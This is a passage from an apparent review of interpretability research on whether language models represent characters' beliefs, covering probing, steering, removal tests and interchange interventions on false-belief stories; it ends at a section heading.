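| The model attributes the wrong belief | The wrong belief, matching the answer | Replacing it with the right belief corrects the answer |
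| The activations reveal the belief only as a by-product, or the probe works it out | The right belief, whatever the model answers | The answer stays the same |

The second row describes misrepresentation, and the overlap suggests that it accounts for a minority of Mistral-7B's errors. In the first row, the model is like the driver who holds an accurate map the wrong way round, and the state can still count as a representation on Yetman's account even though the model reliably fails. The theories disagree about the third row. An informational theory might count the state as an unused representation, but by Harding's criteria it represents nothing for this task. This disagreement is about what "representation" means, so learning more about the model would not settle it.

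The third row also contains two possibilities. Since the best probe beat the 75% ceiling, in at least some stories the model must have combined what Noor saw with what the statement says, so the probe did not do all the inference. But that combination could still be a by-product, or Mistral-7B could have lost it before answering, because the probes read the end of a statement with no question, while the model answered a question with two options.

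Williams and colleagues, whose experiment Ritchie and colleagues report, scanned people's brains as they judged shapes. The shape's category was decodable from the lateral occipital cortex only on trials people got right, but from earlier visual areas on both right and wrong trials. This suggests that only the information in the lateral occipital cortex guided the answers. Belief researchers could run a similar test by using the same stories to probe a model and to question it, then comparing the probe's accuracy when the model answers correctly and incorrectly. If the probe were equally accurate in both cases, it would probably be picking up something that the answer doesn't depend on. A difference would be encouraging but not conclusive, since the decoded information might only correlate with what the model uses.

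Gessell and colleagues doubt that we can learn much from errors. A person in a scanner may have been tired or pressed the wrong button. This is less of a worry for a language model, which researchers can run again on the same story with the options reversed. Gessell and colleagues' more serious objection is that we can't call a state mistaken until we know what it is about. Suppose a classifier trained on living and non-living things labels a cow "non-living". If all the living things in training were small and all the non-living things were large, the brain pattern might have been representing the cow correctly, as large.

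False-belief stories have this ambiguity. If the probe reads "almond milk" for Noor, who missed the swap, the state might misrepresent her belief or correctly represent what is in the pitcher. A third kind of milk would distinguish these possibilities. Suppose another barista, Sam, wrongly thinks the pitcher contains soy milk. If the probe read "soy milk" for Noor, and the model then said that Noor expects soy milk, the state could not be a correct record of the pitcher. Instead, the model would have mistaken Sam's belief for Noor's.

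Cases outside false-belief stories fit different rows of the table. Yang (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, found that models take back a wrong answer only when an internal state marks it as wrong, and that this state often differs from what the models appear to know when asked directly. Steering the state changed whether they took the answer back. The model's behaviour therefore matches the state even when the state is mistaken, as it should if the state is a misrepresentation. By contrast, *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports that failures on medical questions could be decoded from the residual stream but were not corrected by adding a fixed direction to it. The models may not have been using the information, or one fixed direction may be too crude a way to change it. On false-belief questions, Bortoletto and colleagues did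 correct some wrong answers with targeted edits to the activations.

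## Whether the model uses what the probe reads

Mistral-7B often gave the wrong answer about a character's belief when a probe would probably have got it right. If the model attributes the right belief to the character but doesn't use it to answer, strengthening the pattern that the probe found should correct the answer. Zhu and colleagues tested this by steering.

### Pushing along a probe's direction

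Zhu and colleagues ranked the attention heads by how accurately their probes classified the validation examples, and kept the best ones (16 in Mistral-7B). While the model wrote its answer, they changed the output x of each chosen head to

x′ = x + ασθ

where θ is a direction taken from the probe's weights, σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction, and α sets the strength of the push. The later layers then processed the altered activations as usual. The model had to answer a question about the character's belief by choosing between options a) and b).

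The researchers compared four directions. One was random. The protagonist direction makes the probe more confident that the statement is true for the character, and the reversed oracle direction makes it more confident that the statement is false in reality. The joint direction comes from the four-way probe and favours the class "true for the character, false in reality". These are the percentages of correct answers, where "both" means that the model answered both versions of a story correctly:

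| Direction added | Mistral-7B: sees change | Misses it | Both | DeepSeek-7B: sees change | Misses it | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 33 | 31 | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| Random | 97 | 33 | 32 | 72 | 49 | 40 |
| Protagonist | 96 | 30 | 29 | 73 | 50 | 42 |
| Reversed oracle | 84 | 49 | 41 | 65 | 46 | 44 |
| Joint | 85 | 66 | 58 | 63 | 74 | 38 |

The protagonist direction, which comes from the probe for the label in dispute, had almost no effect. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a strong oracle signal overpowered it. A simpler possibility is that the direction stands for "this statement is true for Noor", in which case adding it could make both options look truer by the same amount and leave the choice between them unchanged. The null result is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the protagonist label.

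But the joint direction's success is also weak evidence that the model uses that label. The four-way probe can succeed even if nothing in the model combines what Noor saw with what the statement says. So pushing along its direction could make the model treat every character as having missed the change, or make it favor the old state of affairs.

### Better tracking or a preference for the old state

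The researchers added the same vectors whether or not the character saw the change, so the vectors carried no information about what she saw. In both models, adding the joint direction raised accuracy when the character missed the change and lowered it when she saw it, as a constant preference for the old state would.

Even the rise in Mistral's "both" score, from 31% to 58%, could come from such a preference. Suppose the model gives "oat milk" a somewhat higher probability when Noor misses the swap than when she sees it, but still rates "almond milk" as more likely in both versions. A constant push towards "oat milk" could then change the answer only in the version where she misses the swap. The score would rise without any improvement in the model's ability to tell the two versions apart.

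Psychologists have a measure that separates this ability from a constant preference:

d′ = z(M) − z(S)

Among stories where the character misses the change, M is the share in which the model names the old state. S is the same share among stories where the character sees the change. The function z converts each share into a position on a normal curve, in standard deviations. Under the measure's assumptions, a constant push toward one answer moves both positions equally, so the difference between them, d′, doesn't change.

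If we count every wrong answer as a choice of the other state, the joint direction raised d′ from 1.2 to 1.4 in Mistral and from 0.5 to 1.0 in DeepSeek, but 100 stories per version are too few to firmly establish either increase. A constant push strong enough to raise Mistral's false-belief accuracy to 66% would have lowered its true-belief accuracy to about 79%, but it was actually 85%. Most of the change in Mistral therefore looks like a shift in preference, perhaps with a small improvement in tracking.

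Zhu and colleagues also printed every answer that changed between right and wrong, which is more revealing than the averages. Steering corrected 33 of Mistral's false-belief answers. In 13 of those, the unsteered model had already named the right belief but put the wrong letter in front of it. In one story, a fisherman named Kofi doesn't notice an approaching storm. The unsteered model chose the letter for "storm" but then wrote that Kofi believes the weather is perfect "(but he is wrong)", and steering corrected the letter.

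Scoring these answers by their content raises the unsteered model's accuracy on the false-belief stories from 33% to at least 46%, which is closer to the probe's 76%. In 17 of the other corrected answers, steering did change which belief the model named.

Some of the steered answers also refer to an earlier time. Cheng doesn't notice a power cut, so he would still believe afterwards that the projector is ready, but the steered model wrote that he believes it is ready "(before the power outage)". Hiro sees the wind snap branches off his bonsai, but the steered model wrote that he believes the tree has overgrown branches "(initially)". These answers fit steering that pushes the model towards how things were earlier better than steering that pushes it towards what the character believes now.

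In DeepSeek, 56 of the 59 changed answers went from b) to a), so much of the effect may have been a change in which letter the model prefers. The "both" score does little to rule this out, because the correct option has the same letter in both versions of every story that the lists show in both. A model that always answers a) would therefore get some stories right in both versions, regardless of their content.

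### Transfer to other questions

Zhu and colleagues then applied the belief task's joint directions to the other two versions of BigToM, one about actions and one about beliefs inferred from actions.

| Model and task | Sees change | Misses it | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, predict the action | 92 → 90 | 30 → 40 | 26 → 33 |
| Mistral-7B, infer the belief from the action | 91 → 73 | 22 → 38 | 16 → 22 |
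| DeepSeek-7B, predict the action | 77 → 75 | 48 → 57 | 31 → 37 |
| DeepSeek-7B, infer the belief from the action | 64 → 57 | 50 → 57 | 29 → 28 |

Random directions changed these scores by at most six points. The probe's directions also raised Mistral's false-belief accuracy on the ToMi benchmark from 63.8% to 71.0%. Steering barely changed Mistral's score on a broad test of general knowledge, from 57.5% to 57.7%.

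The effect therefore doesn't depend on the wording of BigToM's belief questions, and it isn't a general improvement or disruption of the model. But false-belief accuracy rose and true-belief accuracy fell in all four rows of the table, as they would if the directions favoured the old state. The right answer to ToMi's false-belief questions is also an old state, the object's location before someone moved it. A more useful test would be a story in which the character's false belief differs from the old state. For example, Noor's coworker might wrongly tell her that the pitcher now contains soy milk. A push towards her belief should then favour "soy milk", while a push towards the old state should favour "oat milk".

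### Steering without a probe

Bortoletto and colleagues got larger effects with a method that uses no probe, called contrastive activation addition. They gave a model the same story p with two different completions, a positive one c⁺ and a negative one c⁻, and averaged the difference between the residual streams over N such pairs:

v_ℓ = (1/N) Σ [h_ℓ(p, c⁺) − h_ℓ(p, c⁻)]

They then added a multiple of this vector at a single layer while the model answered new questions. On the belief task, Llama-2-13B-chat improved far more than with probe directions:

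| Method | Sees change | Misses it | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 84 | 56 | 47 |
| Probe directions | 84 | 65 | 59 |
| Contrastive vector | 97 | 94 | 91 |

A preference for the old state can't explain this, because accuracy rose sharply in both versions. By the same calculation as before, d′ rose from 1.1 to 3.4.

It is less clear what the vector represents. Bortoletto and colleagues interpret it as the direction for taking another agent's perspective. But if the positive completion always matches the character's belief, it is also always the correct answer, so the average difference could represent correctness in general. Researchers could test this by asking the steered model what the pitcher really contains. Steering should improve the model's answers to that question if the vector represents correctness, but not if it represents Noor's perspective.

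Part of the gain may also come from removing a preference for one letter. Without steering, Llama-2-7B scored exactly 44% in all three tasks when the character sees the change, when she misses it, and on both versions together. It must have been either right in both versions of a story or wrong in both, as would happen if it always picked the same letter and the correct letter didn't change. Three of the Pythia models have the same scores. With the contrastive vector, Llama-2-7B reached only 54% on both versions of the belief task, and a fixed preference for the other letter could nearly explain that. Always picking one letter couldn't get Llama-2-13B-chat to 91%, but the vector might have cancelled a preference that had been hiding what the model could already do.

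The choice of settings also makes some of the results look better than they are. For each score, Bortoletto and colleagues list the strength and layer they used, and these often differ between columns of the same row. Llama-2-13B, without chat training, reached 85% on stories where the character sees the change with the vector at layer 12, and 88% on stories where she misses it with the vector at layer 14. Some entries have a strength of zero, which means no steering, so if they picked the best setting for each score, steering could never appear to lower one. The Llama-2-13B-chat result in the table doesn't have the problem of settings that differ between scores, since all three of its scores come from the same layer and strength.

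They also describe a control in which the event changes nothing, such as a musician starting to play while Noor makes the coffee. They report that steering improved accuracy there too, and conclude that steering doesn't damage other abilities. But the published control scores are identical to the true-belief scores for all 12 models, before and after steering, and the settings are identical too. Most likely, one table repeats the other's results, so the control adds no evidence.

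The vector transferred to other tasks, as in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. Llama-2-13B-chat's score on both versions rose from 38% to 54% for predicting an action, and from 31% to 87% for inferring the belief from an action. In the example Bortoletto and colleagues print, the belief-inference task offers the same two answers, word for word, as the original belief task, so the shared wording may partly explain the larger gain.

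### What a successful push leaves open

Steering tests whether changing the activations can change the answer, which doesn't settle whether the model normally gets its answer from them. A strong enough push can produce activations that no story would. When Bortoletto and colleagues reran the probe-based method, they always used a strength of 10, 15 or 20. In the formula for x′, a strength of 20 means a push of 20 standard deviations along the chosen direction, while activations from ordinary text would rarely lie more than a few standard deviations from their average.

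Makelov and colleagues, in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), describe a different way to be misled, which can happen even with modest changes. They studied interventions that copy activations along one direction from one run into another, but their example works for steering too. Take a network with one input x, three hidden units and one output y. One set of weights that gives the result is

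h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x, y = 2h₂ + h₃

The output doesn't depend on h₁, and h₂ is zero for every input, so the network computes y entirely through h₃. The direction v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0) mixes h₁ and h₂. A probe can read x perfectly along v because h₁ varies with x. Adding c·v to the hidden units changes the output by √2·c because it changes h₂. The direction can therefore be used both to read x and to steer the output, even though the network doesn't use it for any input. Makelov and colleagues call h₂ a dormant pathway because it affects the output only when an intervention activates it.

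Something similar can happen in a real language model. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares two of Makelov and colleagues' results from a task where the model must favour one name over another. Copying activations along a single misleading direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while copying the whole output of the same component, which includes that direction, increased it by 8%. The paper also notes a reply by Wu and colleagues, who argue that such effects can still be meaningful. The direction that Makelov and colleagues regard as genuine also had a larger effect than copying the full activations, so a larger effect from a single direction doesn't prove that the effect is illusory.

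Random directions are a poor safeguard against this problem, because a random direction is unlikely to activate a particular dormant pathway. Makelov and colleagues recommend splitting a direction into the part that affects later computation and the part that doesn't, then checking how much the activations normally vary along each. In the small network, they vary along h₁ and not at all along h₂. For the belief directions, researchers would check whether activations along the part that changes the answers differ between stories where Noor sees the swap and stories where she misses it. If they hardly differed, the model couldn't normally be using that part to tell those stories apart.

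### Removing the information

Researchers can test whether a model relies on a piece of information by removing it. Ravichander and colleagues gave a reason to run such tests in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020). They trained models on versions of a task that did or did not require a given grammatical property, such as verb tense or whether the subject was singular. Probes decoded the property about equally well in both cases, even when the models learned their word embeddings from scratch and so could not have inherited the property from pretrained embeddings.

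Applying the finding to belief requires some caution, because almost any property is sometimes useful to a model trained to predict all kinds of text. Knowing what a character believes, for example, helps predict what they say next. But the model might not use that information when it answers a two-option question about Noor.

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar and colleagues made removal a general test by erasing a property from a model's activations and measuring how the model's predictions changed. For example, they removed part-of-speech information and passed the remaining activations to the layer that predicts words. They found that when a probe could read a property accurately, this did not mean that the model used the property to predict words.

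Erasing a property is harder than it sounds. A common shortcut is to delete only the direction that the probe found, by subtracting the activations' component along it:

h′ = h − (h·w)w

where w has length 1. Researchers then treat a large loss of accuracy as evidence that the model needed the information, and no loss as evidence that it didn't. Jiang showed in 2026 that neither conclusion follows, because the information is usually still there. In every case Jiang checked, a new probe trained after the deletion recovered the original accuracy. In one network that tracked whether a string contained an odd number of ones, probe accuracy was 98.7% before the deletion and 98.8% after it.

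Deleting what a probe reads can give misleading results in two ways. Suppose a model stores the same fact y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, y), from which a new probe can still read the fact. If later layers read only the first copy, the deletion harms the model's performance even though the fact can still be decoded. If they read only the second, the deletion has no effect even though the model depends on the fact.

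Jiang therefore used the procedure behind amnesic probing. It deletes one direction, trains a new probe, deletes that probe's direction too, and repeats until no linear probe beats chance or a preset limit is reached. For comparison, Jiang deleted the same number of random directions, because removing many directions can damage a model regardless of what they contain. The results reversed the earlier conclusion. On two tasks that required keeping a running record, deleting one direction had reduced the small networks' accuracy by between 0 and 4.9%. Repeated deletion removed between 78% and 98% of their accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while random deletions removed at most 4%.

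In one network in the tenth combination, by contrast, a new probe was only 51.4% accurate, barely above chance, after Jiang removed 23 directions, but the network still solved the task well. The information had been decodable, but the network didn't need it in that form at that layer.

Jiang also found that in Pythia-160M, fine-tuned to track nested brackets, probe accuracy peaked at layer 11, but deleting the probe's direction did the most damage at layer 7. The same mismatch could affect Zhu and colleagues' results, because they used probe accuracy to choose which heads to steer. The heads where a probe reads the protagonist label most accurately may not be the ones that matter most to the answer.

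The steering experiments on BigToM did not include a removal test, which would be hard to run well. At layer 10, researchers could erase only the combination of what Noor saw and what the statement says, but later layers could then combine the two facts again, and the model might perform as well as before even if it normally used the combination. If they instead erased whether Noor saw the swap, the model should fail the belief question whether or not it used the pattern the probe read. They would have to erase the combination at layer 10 and every later layer, while checking that both separate facts remained readable.

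The dataset is also too small. A new probe trained on about 400 pairs of story and statement, in Mistral's 4,096-dimensional residual stream, could fall to chance because it had too little data to find the remaining information, and researchers would wrongly conclude that they had erased it. A convincing test for belief would need thousands of varied stories. Jiang trained on 50,000 sequences and still could not fully erase the information from most of the pretrained models within the budget. Even complete erasure would only stop linear probes from reading the information, which could survive in a nonlinear form.

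## What copying activations between runs reveals

Steering adds the same vector to the model's activations for every story, so a changed answer shows only that some change to the activations can affect the answer. An interchange intervention is a more specific test. Researchers run the model on two texts, copy some of the activations from one run into the other, and predict which answer the model should give if it works the way they think it does.

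### A small example

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, discuss a case from arithmetic. Suppose that a model adds two-digit numbers as children learn to, carrying a 1 when the ones digits add up to more than 9. For 27 + 64 it carries and gets 91, and for 18 + 11 it doesn't carry and gets 29. To test whether certain activations hold the carry, researchers would:

1. run the model on 18 + 11 and save those activations
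2. run it on 27 + 64 and overwrite the same activations with the saved ones
3. let the remaining layers finish.

If the activations hold the carry, the model should now output 81, which is 27 + 64 without the carry. If they hold the finished answer, it should output 29, and if they hold nothing relevant, it should still output 91. Neither run produces 81 on its own, so that output is hard to explain unless the copying transferred something like a carry.

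Researchers state the hypothesis as a small algorithm with named intermediate values. They make the same swap in the algorithm and in the network, and the share of cases where the two outputs match is the interchange intervention accuracy. If the outputs always match, the algorithm counts as a causal abstraction of the network, which means a simpler description that behaves the same way under these swaps. The copied activations come from a real text, unlike activations pushed by 20 standard deviations, but mixing two runs can still produce a combination that no single text would.

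### Bob's bottle and Carla's cup

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash and colleagues applied this method to belief. They wrote a set of stories, CausalToM, in which two characters each fill a container. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. They asked the model what one character believes a container holds and told it to answer "unknown" if the character has no belief about it. Unless the story says otherwise, neither character sees what the other does.

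Most models they tried did poorly on these questions. They chose three that scored above 80% both with and without sentences about who can see whom: Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Each experiment used 80 pairs of stories that the model answered correctly, so the results describe only how these models succeed.

The algorithm that Prakash and colleagues propose relies on ordering IDs, internal tags that record whether something is the first or second of its kind. Bob is the first character, the bottle the first object and beer the first drink. For a question about Bob and the bottle, the steps are:

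1. At the word "beer", the model stores the IDs of Bob and the bottle next to the drink's own ID.
2. When the question arrives, the model copies the IDs of Bob and the bottle to the last token of the prompt.
3. Attention finds the drink stored with matching IDs and brings back its ID, "first drink". This is the binding lookback.
4. Attention uses that ID to find the drink again and brings back the word "beer". This is the answer lookback.

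In a lookback, the model keeps two copies of the same tag. One copy, the address, sits beside some content earlier in the text, and the other, the pointer, sits where the model will need that content. An attention head compares the two when it decides how much weight to give each earlier token s:

weight on s ∝ exp(q·k_s / √d)

The head computes q from the residual stream at the current token and k_s from the residual stream at token s, and d is the dimension of these vectors. The weight is large when the pointer in q matches the address in k_s. This arrangement suits a model that processes text from left to right, because it labels the contents of the story before the question appears, in a way that will serve many questions.

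### An answer that neither run gives

In the most informative experiment, Prakash and colleagues copied the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, a colon after the word "Answer", from another story into the original, one layer at a time. In the original story, the model should say that Carla believes the cup contains coffee, the second drink. The other story reverses the order of the characters and objects and uses new drinks, so Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea.

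| What the copied activations hold | Predicted answer | Where Llama-3-70B gave this answer |
|---|---|---|
| The ID "first drink" | beer | layers 34–52 |
| The word "tea" | tea | after layer 56 |
| Nothing relevant | coffee | – |

After the copying, the model answers "beer", which is not the answer in either run. If the middle layers had held the content of Carla's belief, the model would have said "tea". Instead, they held an ID pointing to the first drink, which was Bob's beer in the original story. The model replaces this ID with the drink itself between layers 52 and 56.

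Other swaps located the earlier steps. The researchers tested the tags at the drinks with two stories that had the same sentences in opposite orders. They replaced the activations at "coffee" in one story with those at "coffee" in the other, where it came first. The answer switched to the other drink, most reliably at layers 33–38, although copying only the word's meaning would have changed nothing.

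They also swapped the activations at the characters and objects. At layers 20–34, this switched the answer if they held the activations at the drinks fixed, but the effect largely disappeared when they let those update too. The algorithm predicts both results. With the drinks' activations fixed, only the pointer changes, so it no longer matches the right address. The address changes along with the pointer when those activations update, so the two still match.

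Whole-vector swaps gave the same pattern in the other two models. BigToM also provides preliminary evidence, including from a story about oat milk and almond milk like Noor's. In that story, the right answer was "almond milk", which came second. The researchers copied in activations from an unrelated story that didn't mention milk, where the right answer was "thrilling plot", which came first. At layers 33–51, this made Llama-3-70B switch to "oat milk".

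### Adding who can see whom

Some versions of the story add that Bob can observe Carla's actions but she cannot observe his. Bob then also has a belief about the cup. Prakash and colleagues propose that the model tags the sentence about visibility with a visibility ID and later uses this tag to look up what the observed character did.

Researchers copied activations from a story in which the character could see to one in which the character could not, then checked whether the model's answer changed from "unknown" to the right drink. Copying at the visibility sentence worked at layers 10–23, and copying at the question and the answer token worked after layer 31. Between those ranges, the answer changed only when they copied at both places. A lookback explains this gap because its pointer and address are copies of the same tag, and changing only one leaves them mismatched.

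Blocking attention to earlier sentences suggests that this lookback retrieves the observed character's ordering ID, but the researchers couldn't confirm this with only two characters. With three characters, none of the three models answered the visibility questions consistently.

CausalToM's more important limitation for studying false belief is that each character's belief about a container is either true or missing. If Carla believes the cup contains coffee, it does, so a mechanism that retrieved who put what where would give the same answers as one that represented beliefs. BigToM includes false beliefs, but its stories allowed fewer of the controlled swaps.

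### What a lookup means for probes

A probe can find only what is in the activations at the layer and token position it reads. In Llama-3-70B, a probe on the last token at layer 40 could find "first drink" but miss "beer". At layer 60 it could find "beer", but it would be reading the answer the model is about to give. Failure at either layer wouldn't show that the model had lost the information about Bob's belief, because the information needed for the answer could still be at an earlier token.

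The model therefore need not work out what Bob believes is in the bottle before the question is asked. It stores labelled parts from the story, and the question determines how it combines them. Whether those parts already count as a stored representation of Bob's belief depends on which theory of representation one accepts. The model certainly links Bob, the bottle and beer, and uses that link, but the results can be explained without a separate mark meaning "true according to Bob".

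In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) found a similar pattern in smaller models. Their prompts described two objects, each with two colours in different contexts, and then mentioned one object again. A probe at that mention decoded the object's colours only slightly better than the other object's, by 7 percentage points in Qwen2.5-3B. The advantage disappeared within about 16 sentences of filler. They conclude that the model rereads the value from its source instead of carrying it forward.

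If Mistral-7B works in a similar way, Zhu and colleagues may have probed it at a point where it had little need to look up what Noor thought, because it had not been given a question about her. That could help explain why the protagonist label could be decoded from so few heads. No one has traced lookbacks in Mistral-7B, however, so this is only a possibility.

Ordering IDs also complicate the worry about cues. These models rely partly on order of mention to find the right answer, so a probe that tracks which drink came first has not necessarily found a shortcut. If a researcher balanced order across stories and the probe then failed, the balancing might have hidden part of the mechanism.

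Llama-3-70B used a pointer to the answer in both CausalToM and BigToM, but the pointer occupied substantially different subspaces in the two datasets. A probe trained on one set of stories could therefore fail on the other even though the model was doing the same thing in both.

### One slot for what is believed and what is true

Anna believes her cup is blue, but it is red. A model must distinguish the cup's actual colour from the one she believes it has. Steele and colleagues wanted to find what in the model stores the colour and what determines which of the two the model outputs.

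Copying a whole activation vector would move everything in it. They therefore used distributed alignment search, which learns a small set of directions to copy while the model itself stays fixed:

h′ = h + PPᵀ(h_donor − h)

Here h is the original vector, h_donor is the vector from the other run, and the columns of P are perpendicular vectors of length 1. Multiplying by PPᵀ keeps only the part of the difference between h_donor and h that lies along those columns. Training adjusts P until copying this part makes the model answer with the colour from the donor text. If the donor text says that Anna believes the cup is red, a model that would have answered "blue" should now answer "red".

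At the colour word, they trained one such subspace on questions about belief and another on questions about reality, then tested each on the other kind of question. The subspaces were nearly interchangeable, which they should not have been if the model stored believed colours separately from true ones. After subtracting the effect of random subspaces, a subspace's effect on the other kind of question was 95% of its effect on its own kind in Qwen2.5-14B, 89% in Mistral-7B and 87% in OLMo-2-7B. With materials instead of colours, the figure for Qwen2.5-14B was 94%.

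Steele and colleagues call this subspace a value slot. It holds "blue" without marking it as Anna's belief or as a fact. The model uses the same slot for beliefs it must infer. A subspace trained on sentences that directly state Anna's belief also controlled answers about what Carol thinks after seeing only one of two painters, and a subspace trained on inferred beliefs controlled answers about stated ones. This transfer was between 74% and 97% in the base models, but in the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, transfer in one direction dropped to 47%. In the base Qwen2.5-7B, changing which painter Carol saw flipped the inferred belief in 99% of cases, while adding a sentence about visibility did not change stated beliefs.

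### Routers at the question

If the slot doesn't distinguish belief from reality, something else must. Steele and colleagues looked at the last token of the question. They took activations from a text about a different object of a different colour, such as one in which someone believes a bowl is green, and copied a small part of them into a run about Anna's cup.

As with the beer, the colours were chosen so that competing hypotheses predict different answers. The model should output "green" if the copied part carried a colour, and "blue", the colour Anna believes the cup to be, if it carried the instruction to answer from someone's belief. The model gave the believed colour in every case. Copying the part from a text about reality instead made the model give the cup's true colour.

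They call these subspaces routers. The belief router and the reality router seem to be separate mechanisms, because in the three main models the wrong router achieved at most 16% of the right one's effect, well under the 30% limit they had set before testing Mistral and OLMo. In the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a router trained on "believes" also worked for "reckons" and "is convinced", so it doesn't merely detect one verb. As a check, the researchers copied a belief router into a question that was already about belief. This should have changed nothing, but in the Qwen models it partly disrupted the answer.

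The next experiment removed the routers from ordinary runs, with nothing copied in. These are the shares of correct answers before and after removing the router that matches the question:

| Model | Questions about belief | Questions about reality |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.956 → 0.000 | 1.000 → 0.022 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.60 → 0.00 | 0.77 → 0.02 |

Without the belief router, the model tended to answer questions about Anna's belief with the true colour, and without the reality router, it tended to answer questions about the facts with the believed one. Removing eight random directions, or a router belonging to the other position, had almost no effect.

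This is much stronger evidence of use than the steering experiments on BigToM provide, though the test could be more precise. Removing a component sets it to zero, which may be an unusual value and so may change the answer on its own. Replacing the component with its average over many prompts would show how much of the collapse comes from losing the information.

### A perfect probe beside the slot

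The same study contains the clearest case of a probe and an intervention giving different results at the same place in a model. Steele and colleagues trained a linear probe on the activations at the colour words in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to tell whether a colour came from the sentence about belief or the sentence about reality. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two classes, was 1.000 in layers 1 to 28. Yet intervening on the slot at that word, the part that controls which colour the model gives, changes answers about both belief and reality.

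The perfect score is less impressive because the words just before the colour, such as "Anna believes" or "In reality", already determine the label, and a single layer of attention can carry that information to the colour. A score of 1.000 from layer 1 suggests that the probe detects which kind of sentence the colour is in. The protagonist label in Noor's story is harder to decode because it requires an inference.

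Copying the slot's contents from one run to another changes the colour, whichever question the model is answering. This shows that the model does not keep believed and true colours apart by storing them differently in the slot. A researcher with only the probe might have concluded that the model does store them differently at the colour word, along the probe's direction.

These results don't show that the model ignores what the probe reads. Suppose the activations at a colour word have two parts, (c, f), where c is the colour and f marks the kind of sentence. When the question is about Anna, the model could use f to find the right word and then fetch c from it. The probe would read f perfectly, and copying c would change answers to both kinds of question, as observed. This model would need f, but a model that found the right word by its ordering ID could give the same results without using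 f.

The method could not separate these cases, because it trained the slot to change the colour, not to change which word the model takes the colour from. Steele and colleagues write that the frame information is present at the token, and claim only that the slot is not the component that selects between belief and reality. They also suggest that their router may resemble the pointer in a lookback, which would need an address to match. Researchers could test whether the model uses f as an address by swapping f between "blue" and "red" while leaving the colours in place. If it does, it should now output that Anna thinks the cup is red.

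In other models, how well probes decode information from activations does not always match how much those activations affect the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches in both directions in vision models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from activations for the parts of the image showing the objects, but copying those activations no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, copying them flipped the answer, although probes could recover little about the count. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports a mismatch like the one in the final layer. In Qwen3 14B, the directions that revealed how concepts are related only weakly controlled the model's predictions.

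A component that controls one answer may not control another that depends on the same fact. In their companion paper, Steele and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B a rule that assigns blue and green things to Anna and red and brown things to Ben. A subspace trained to change the reported colour did so every time but never changed who received the object. Another subspace changed the recipient every time and the reported colour in 32% of cases. The separation was less clean in Falcon3-3B. A slot that controls what a model says Anna thinks might therefore not control what the model predicts she will do. The belief experiments by Steele and colleagues tested only the colour that the model names.

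### Fitting a mechanism that the model lacks

Distributed alignment search involves training, so, as with probes, the training may create a mechanism rather than find one. Researchers look for an algorithm's intermediate values by transforming the activations with a reversible function, called an alignment map, and then swapping part of the result. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if this map can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm can be matched to any network that solves the task, under fairly mild assumptions.

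Like a powerful probe, the map can perform the computation itself. It can recover the text from the activations, calculate what the algorithm would output after the swap, and return activations that produce that output.

Sutter and colleagues found that this also happens in practice. In one task, the model completes sentences in which Kristi gives something to her friend Juana. With complex maps, they reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The maps failed on names that were absent from training, so testing on new material helps. Linear maps followed the model's ability much more closely, but they too sometimes scored higher than the model.

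Steele and colleagues knew of this result and took several precautions. They kept the map linear, reported effects relative to random subspaces, and tested on held-out items. They also relied on results they had not trained for, such as the transfer from belief to reality and the finding that neither router could replace the other. Finally, they removed the routers from ordinary runs.

*Parasite Features* appeared four months later and weakens the first of these precautions. Sutter and colleagues show that a linear map can combine two unrelated directions, one that a probe could use to tell inputs apart and one that happens to steer the output. In Pythia-1b, they combined the direction separating "man" from "woman" with one that favours "are" over "is". Copying activations along the combined direction made the subject's gender appear to control whether the verb was plural, but English has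 no such rule and the model doesn't follow one.

The carry in two-digit addition is another case. In Llama-3.1-8B, a learned map could make the model answer 81 for 27 + 64, as predicted. But when the researchers deleted the two directions the map used, the model still got 98.8% of its sums right, down from 99.1%, so it evidently didn't need those directions to carry. An answer that neither run gives is therefore strong evidence only if the researchers did not train the intervention to produce it.

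The maps in these experiments were slightly more flexible than the ones Steele and colleagues used, and the simpler kind worked less well. Sutter and colleagues prove that the simpler kind can also give misleading results, though under stricter conditions. Comparisons with random subspaces do little to prevent this, for the same reason as with dormant pathways. Removal tests are more informative. Deleting the false carry lowered Llama's accuracy by 0.3 percentage points, whereas deleting the belief router eliminated all of OLMo-2-7B's correct answers about belief. Much of the case for the routers therefore depends on removal tests in two models, one of which answered only 60% of the belief questions correctly before removal.

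*Whose Effect Is It?* recommends also comparing the results with those from copying the whole activation vector. Copying the whole vector involves no training, so any effect comes from the network. Across six small models, a learned direction changed the output significantly more than the whole vector did at 16,489 of 18,221 places. At 4,300 places, the learned direction had an effect, usually small, while the whole vector had no significant effect. For the routers, researchers could copy the whole vector at the question's last token, at a layer before the model has fetched a colour, and check whether this also selects the believed colour.

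Prakash and colleagues copied whole vectors. They also trained masks to pick out smaller parts of them, using 80 pairs for training and 80 for validation, and the objection to learned subspaces also applies to those results. But the change from coffee to beer occurred without a mask, so mask training could not have produced it.

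## Whether the content is belief or something more general

Removing one small subspace, the belief router, stopped OLMo-2-7B from answering any question about Anna's belief correctly. At least one model therefore uses an internal state to pick out what a character believes. That state could still be about something broader than belief. A diary, a map or an old photograph can differ from the facts as Anna's belief does, and a model might handle all of them the same way.

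### A photograph that is out of date

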